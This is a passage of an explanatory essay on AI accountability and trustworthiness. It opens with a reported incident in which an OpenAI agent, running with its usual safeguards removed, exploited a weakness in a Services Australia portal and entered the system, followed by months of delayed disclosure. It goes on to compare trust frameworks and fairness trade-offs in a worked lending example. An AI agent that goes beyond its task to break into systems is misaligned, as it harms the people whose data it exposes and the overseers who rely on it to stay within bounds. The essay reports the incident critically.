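| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by the end of this period, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
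| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office did not know |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. In the email, OpenAI described the weakness in the portal, said that one of its models had exploited it, and offered a briefing. This provided information and part of an explanation, but OpenAI treated Services Australia mainly as the owner of a faulty website. The agency and the government also had reason to judge OpenAI's conduct.

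OpenAI owed an account to Services Australia, whose system its agent had entered, and to the government, which looks after the data on the public's behalf. Services Australia owed one to its minister, Katy Gallagher, for the weakness in the portal and the delay in reading the email. The minister answers to parliament, and she released the documents on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman requested them. Australians could learn what had happened largely because parliament had the power to question the minister.

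The case is a poor example of a responsibility gap. A company that gives an agent internet access and removes its usual safeguards can foresee that it might enter systems it shouldn't, even if nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that the agent would attack this particular portal. By the epilepsy argument, being able to foresee this is enough to make the company responsible. Services Australia's responsibility for securing its portal does not cancel OpenAI's, since each can be fully answerable.

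Much of the political anger was about the delay. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that officials were furious that OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. According to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. These were informal consequences of the kind Bovens describes.

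The episode gives people reasons to change their trust in AI agents of this kind, in OpenAI and in the Australian government. The break-in is evidence against trusting such an agent to stay within its task. OpenAI's search through billions of old runs suggests some good faith, because a company that wanted to hide its failures would not look for them so thoroughly. The 54 days before that search produced a record may reflect the difficulty of searching, but that difficulty does not explain the further 29 days before OpenAI told anyone at Services Australia. The unread email is evidence about the government's own procedures. Establishing how far the Australian public's trust changed would take surveys from before and after the disclosure.

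The government has since set up a taskforce, and the breach has strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI emailed a general inbox, with no designated body to notify and no deadline to meet. The law could name the body that companies must notify and set a deadline.

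## How understandability, fairness, accountability and responsibility affect one another

Guidelines for AI usually list accountability alongside fairness, transparency and several other qualities, and describe AI that has them all as "trustworthy". But improving one of these qualities in a model can make another worse, and some are of little use without the rest.

### The official lists

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover people's ability to make their own choices and oversee the system, its safety and reliability, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness (together with diversity and non-discrimination), effects on society and the environment, and accountability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, also lists seven items: validity and reliability; safety; security and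 resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; protection of privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted five principles in 2019 and amended them in 2024.

| List | Understandability | Fairness | Accountability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European expert group | Part of transparency | A requirement, with diversity and non-discrimination | A requirement | No separate item |
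| NIST | A characteristic | A characteristic | A characteristic, with transparency | No separate item |
| OECD | A principle, with transparency | Part of the principle on human rights and democratic values | A principle | No separate item |

All three lists are voluntary. NIST's comes from version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency is replacing. On 9 December 2026, it released a draft of the successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026).

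The European expert group's list of requirements does not include responsibility. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared the list with ten reviews of ethical guidelines and found that responsibility was among the principles that came up most often in the reviews. One reason for the omission may be that the lists mostly describe AI systems, while duties and blame belong to people. NIST does mention a "joint responsibility of all AI actors" to decide whether AI suits a given purpose. When a developer, a vendor and a lender share a duty like this, each can easily leave it to the others.

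ISO/IEC TS 5723, a 2022 vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, offers a list and also defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This definition sensibly requires evidence, but it doesn't specify whose expectations count. A lender expects a flag to be right equally often in every group, and a creditworthy applicant expects the same chance of a loan whichever group she belongs to. In the earlier example with groups A and B, a model that caught 80% of group B's defaulters would have to miss 80% of group A's defaulters, instead of 20%, to meet both expectations, and no lender would accept that.

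The EU AI Act aims to promote trustworthy AI but does not define the term. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that the Act turns the expert group's requirements into binding duties for high-risk systems, including models that score people's creditworthiness. Providers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, give instructions to the organisations that use the system, and make human oversight possible. On Ferrario and Hatherley's reading, a system is trustworthy in a particular setting if it works there as these requirements specify. A loan model could therefore comply with the Act and still not deserve an applicant's trust on a matter the requirements don't cover.

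*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents and found trust among the principles in only 28. The documents converged instead on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy.

Researchers don't agree on what trustworthiness is either. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading conferences on AI ethics and found seven themes in how they understood it:

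- transparency
- audits, benchmarks and compliance
- how human the system seems
- ethical considerations such as fairness
- effects on society and the regulation of AI
- justified reliance on a system's technical reliability
- established models of trust, such as those of Mayer and of Lee and See, and official definitions

These themes overlap, but some conflict. Researchers who stress transparency want to see how a model works, while those who stress reliability may accept an opaque model if it performs well. A lender's model could be trustworthy by one standard and not by the other, even if nobody has made a mistake. Of the 43 papers, 34 reported no method for verifying or validating trustworthiness.

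### Why a combined score misleads

Some researchers combine the qualities on their list into a single score. Suppose a loan model scores 0.9 for understandability, 0.9 for accountability, 0.8 for how clearly the lender has assigned responsibility, and 0.2 for fairness. The average is 0.7. A model that scores 0.7 on all four has the same average, so a buyer who saw only the average could not tell which model treats some applicants unfairly.

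Other formulas help only a little. Multiplying the four ratings and taking the fourth root gives more weight to low values, but the result is still 0.6. Reporting only the lowest rating gives 0.2, which fits NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". But choosing the lowest rating makes sense only if 0.2 for fairness is as bad as 0.2 for understandability, and the two have no common unit.

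In *A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models*, Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues calculate 23 metrics and convert each to a score from 1 to 5. They combine the metrics into four "pillars" (fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability), then average the pillars, with equal weights unless the user changes them.

Some of the metrics have little to do with the pillar they belong to. For accountability, the program checks things like how the developers divided their data between training and testing, how they handled missing values, and whether they completed a factsheet about the model. A lender could get full marks for accountability without being answerable to anybody. Only four of the seven fairness metrics compare groups of people, while the other three measure how well the model fits its data and how evenly the training records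 cover the possible outcomes. If all seven count equally, a model that scores the minimum of 1 on every group comparison and the maximum of 5 on the other three gets (4 × 1 + 3 × 5)/7 for fairness, or about 2.7. If it also scores 5 on each of the other pillars, its overall score is about 4.4 out of 5.

Adjustable weights help a developer compare versions of a model for a particular job. They are less reassuring in a published score, because a lender could choose weights that favor its own model.

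Papademas and colleagues adapt PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages, to AI systems. They represent a system as a network, with arrows that connect its components to aspects of a requirement such as transparency. PageRank gives a high score to anything that many high-scoring items point to. A variant called TrustRank starts from items that people have marked as trusted and passes trust along the arrows.

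In one hypothetical system, PageRank gave traceability a score of 0.34 and explainability 0.19. When Papademas and colleagues marked three components as trusted and ran TrustRank on the same system, the order reversed, with traceability at 0.11 and explainability at 0.27. The scores always add up to 1, however well the components work, so they can indicate which parts of a system depend on which others, but not whether the system deserves trust. Papademas and colleagues offer the method as a complement to other assessments and accept that a network of connections cannot fully capture trustworthiness.

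Keeping the results for each property separate is more informative than combining them. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a system by a *profile* of its properties and set levels for acceptable performance. If a regulator required at least 0.6 on every property, a lender could not make up for a 0.2 on fairness by writing better explanations.

### Six pairs

Understandability, fairness, accountability and responsibility make six pairs. In most pairs, one property supports the other in some ways and hinders it in others.

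| Pair | Support | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability and fairness | An aid: explanations can expose unfair treatment | Explanations can also disguise it, and simpler models can be less fair |
| Understandability and accountability | Partly a precondition: a forum needs records and reasons, but not always a readable model | Publishing a model's details can help people to cheat it |
| Understandability and responsibility | A precondition for blame: people must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing | An explanation can shift blame to someone with little control |
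| Fairness and accountability | Each aids the other: fairness gives the forum a standard, and the forum gives the lender a reason to meet it | Checking fairness requires sensitive data |
| Fairness and responsibility | A precondition for repair: somebody must have the job of correcting unfairness | People may look for a culprit when there is none |
| Accountability and responsibility | An aid: a forum can ask better questions if it knows who had which task | Staff who fear blame may record less |

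### When explanations expose unfairness and when they disguise it

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) lists ten interactions between ethical aims. In one, greater transparency may reveal unfairness to a system's designers or users, who may then press for a fairer system. For example, an explanation might show them that a model counted an applicant's sex against her.

Unfairness is harder to spot when a model uses a proxy for group membership, such as a postcode. A true explanation can still leave the proxy out. For instance, if an applicant's postcode and her irregular income contributed equally to a refusal, the lender could mention only the income, and she would not learn that her postcode, which she would have objected to, was also a reason.

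*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) tested how explanations affect fairness. Participants read short biographies and guessed each person's occupation with advice from an AI. The explanations highlighted words relevant to the job for some participants and words associated with gender for others. Which words were highlighted affected how fair participants thought the AI was, and those who thought it less fair overrode it more often.

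Neither type of explanation helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Explanations that showed gendered words led people to override advice that fitted gender stereotypes, which made decisions fairer. Explanations that showed job-related words led them to accept more of the mistakes that fitted those stereotypes. Lenders may face the same problem. "Irregular income" looks as relevant to a loan as a job-related word does to an occupation, so a loan officer who sees it in an explanation may stop looking for unfairness.

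Explaining the AI's fairness directly, as the researchers did in the 2026 parole experiment, may work better than listing the features it used.

### Why a simpler model can be less fair

A simple model is easier to understand partly because it ignores differences between people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2019), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, show that this can harm a disadvantaged group. Under their assumptions, every simple model has a more complex alternative that is more accurate and more equitable. They also show that simplicity gives the decision-maker a reason to use group membership, even when group membership would predict nothing more if the model included the facts it ignores.

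In this example, a lender has 200 applicants with irregular incomes, 100 each from groups A and B. In both groups, 10% of applicants with savings default, as do 40% of those without. In group A 80 people have savings, compared with 40 in group B. The average default rate is therefore 16% in group A, 28% in group B and 22% overall. As before, a repaid loan earns $1,000, a default costs $4,000, and the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%.

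| What the model considers | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income only | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Irregular income and group | 100 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Irregular income and savings | 80 | 40 | $60,000 |

With the simplest model, the lender refuses everybody. If the lender adds group membership to the model, it makes money but refuses everyone in group B, including the 40 people with savings. Adding savings instead is better for both the lender and group B.

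A more complex model is fairer only if the lender chooses the right extra facts and has enough records to learn from them. If few people in group B had ever received a loan, a complex model might learn little about their savings and pick up many chance patterns in the data. A simple, readable model is also easier to check, but a lender should compare it with a more detailed one before assuming that it is fairer.

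### Checking fairness requires sensitive data

To compare how often a lending model wrongly refuses people of different races, somebody has to know the applicants' races. Many applicants would rather not tell a lender, and a lender that holds the information could misuse it.

A lender without this information might guess each applicant's group from her name and address, but wrong guesses make the model look fairer than it is. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20% of creditworthy people in group A and 5% in group B, the two groups are equally large, and the lender guesses correctly for 80% of each. If the guessing errors are unrelated to the flags, the lender will measure a rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17% for group A and 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8% for group B, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of the true 15.

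Protecting people's privacy can also make a model less fair. *Differential privacy* adds random noise so that outsiders cannot learn much about any one person. Sanderson and colleagues report that this usually reduces a model's overall accuracy only slightly, but can reduce it considerably more for under-represented groups. For example, noise that hardly affects the figures for thousands of salaried borrowers could obscure those for a few dozen self-employed ones.

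A lender can reduce the conflict by having an independent auditor hold the data on race and sex, and by keeping it from the staff who decide on loans. The EU AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

### What a forum needs to understand

NIST states that "accountability presupposes transparency", and Sanderson and colleagues call transparency a necessary component of accountability. This is true if transparency means access to information, but a forum does not always need a model that people can read. NIST distinguishes between what happened in a system, how it reached a decision, and why, and records can often show what happened.

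Past decisions made by a complex model can be easier to investigate than those made by a simple one, if the lender using the complex model keeps better records. Suppose a lender uses a model that nobody can follow, but has kept every version of it, the data each applicant supplied, the threshold in force on each date, the test results, and the name of the manager who approved each change. A regulator can rerun any refusal, see what happens if the applicant's income changes, and ask the manager why she approved a model with such poor results for the self-employed. The regulator would have more difficulty investigating a lender whose model fits on a printed card but who has no record of which card was in use last March. Unnoticed updates cause the same difficulty, and Ferrario and Hatherley warn that they weaken accountability and audits.

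An applicant needs something more specific, because she wants to know why the lender refused *her*. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's guide for American financial firms, connects explainability with the notices lenders send to applicants they refuse. A lender that cannot identify the main reasons for a score cannot write an honest notice, however good its records are.

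Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue in *Seeing without knowing* that disclosure may achieve little if the people who receive it cannot make the organisation change. It may make them more cynical, because they can see the misconduct continue. An organisation can also release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. For example, a lender could publish 5,000 pages of test results in which the error rate for self-employed applicants appears only once.

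Disclosure can also help people cheat. A freelancer who knows that an irregular income adds 7 points to the predicted risk could pass her earnings through a friend who pays her the same amount every month. Sanderson and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider who should receive which information. The regulator could see the whole model while applicants see only the reasons for the decisions about them, but applicants would then depend on the regulator to notice a bad rule.

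### Knowledge, control and blame

Blame requires both knowledge and control, and at a lender these often belong to different people. A developer may know that the model works poorly for self-employed applicants but have no say in how the lender uses it. The head of credit makes that decision but has never asked about the self-employed. The loan officer signs the refusal without knowing of the problem, and could not override the score even if she knew.

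The head of credit cannot excuse herself by saying she did not know, because finding out was part of her job. If lenders could avoid blame by not knowing, they would have a reason to buy models nobody understands and leave them untested.

Better explanations can spread responsibility more widely, but not always fairly. Suppose the lender adds a warning to the officer's screen that the score may be less accurate for self-employed applicants. She now has the knowledge she lacked, but she still has very little control if she has five minutes for each file and needs a manager's permission to override a score. When a refusal turns out to be wrong, the lender can point out that it warned her. To make her actually responsible, it would also have to give her enough time to review each file and the authority to override scores.

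Unfairness can arise without anyone being at fault. NIST divides bias in AI into systemic bias, computational and statistical bias, and human-cognitive bias, and notes that each can occur without prejudice or intent to discriminate. If self-employed people are rare in the lender's records because few of them used to apply, nobody may be to blame for the gap, but the lender still needs to make someone responsible for closing it. If a regulator asks only who was at fault, its inquiry could end without any change to the model.

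Blame can also weaken accountability. A developer who expects to be punished for every fault has a reason not to record the ones she finds, and the regulator depends on those records. Lenders could address this by treating honest reports of faults differently from attempts to conceal them.

### One refused loan from start to finish

Dana, a self-employed designer, applies to the lender whose model fits on a card. The model starts at 10% and adds 3 points for each of her two missed payments and 7 for her irregular income, for a total of 23%. The lender refuses anyone above 20%.

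The refusal letter lists the missed payments and the irregular income, with the points for each. Dana remembers missing one payment but not two. She finds that the credit bureau, which supplied her records, has added somebody else's missed payment to her file. Without it, she would score exactly 20% and get the loan. A letter that said only "your credit score was too low" would have given her nothing to check.

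The card has another fault, which Dana cannot see. When the lender tested it by lending to a random sample of self-employed people who scored 23%, only 12% of them defaulted. By the lender's own threshold, Dana should have got the loan even with two missed payments. She could not have learned this from the letter, because it accurately described a rule that was wrong. Finding the fault requires checking results across many self-employed borrowers.

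Dana appeals. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) proposes ten "pillars" of trust in AI, including *contestability*, a workable way to challenge a decision, and *redress*, a workable way to seek correction of an error. If the officer who hears the appeal could only confirm that 10 + 6 + 7 = 23, Dana would have contestability without redress. This officer can correct the record, so she removes the mistaken payment and approves the loan. The appeal leaves the card unchanged, so the next self-employed applicant who really has missed two payments will still get a refusal.

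Responsibility divides in a similar way. The credit bureau caused the mistake in Dana's file and must correct it. The lender must account to her for its decision even if it could not have noticed the mistake. The developer who set the 7 points using data from mostly salaried borrowers is causally responsible for the fault in the card. The head of credit probably deserves more of the blame, because she had the authority to delay the card until someone tested it on self-employed borrowers. The officer followed a rule she had no power to change.

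Removing one part of the process at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Missing part | Dana | Later self-employed applicants who score 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | She never finds the mistaken payment | The lender can still find the fault in the card |
| Fairness check | She gets her loan on appeal | The lender goes on refusing them |
| Appeal with power to correct | She knows about the mistake but stays refused | The lender can still find the fault in the card |
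| Someone responsible for changing the card | She gets her loan on appeal | The lender knows about the fault but goes on refusing them |

Dana's successful appeal gives her reason to trust the lender a little more to correct mistakes in her file, though one appeal is weak evidence. The appeal gives her no reason to trust the card. If the lender does not publish the results of its fairness check, she may conclude that the card was sound and the bureau was the only problem.

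The officer might draw the same conclusion, since she saw only a mistaken record and a sum that came out right once she corrected the record. If she learns about the 12% default rate, she should trust the card less for self-employed applicants who score 23%, but she has no new reason to doubt it for salaried ones.

How the fault came to light should affect the regulator's trust. If the lender found it, reported it and changed the card, the regulator should trust the faulty version of the card less but has better grounds to trust the lender's testing. If the lender ran the same check but withheld the result until an inspector asked for it, the regulator should trust neither the card nor the managers, however well the lender handled Dana's appeal.
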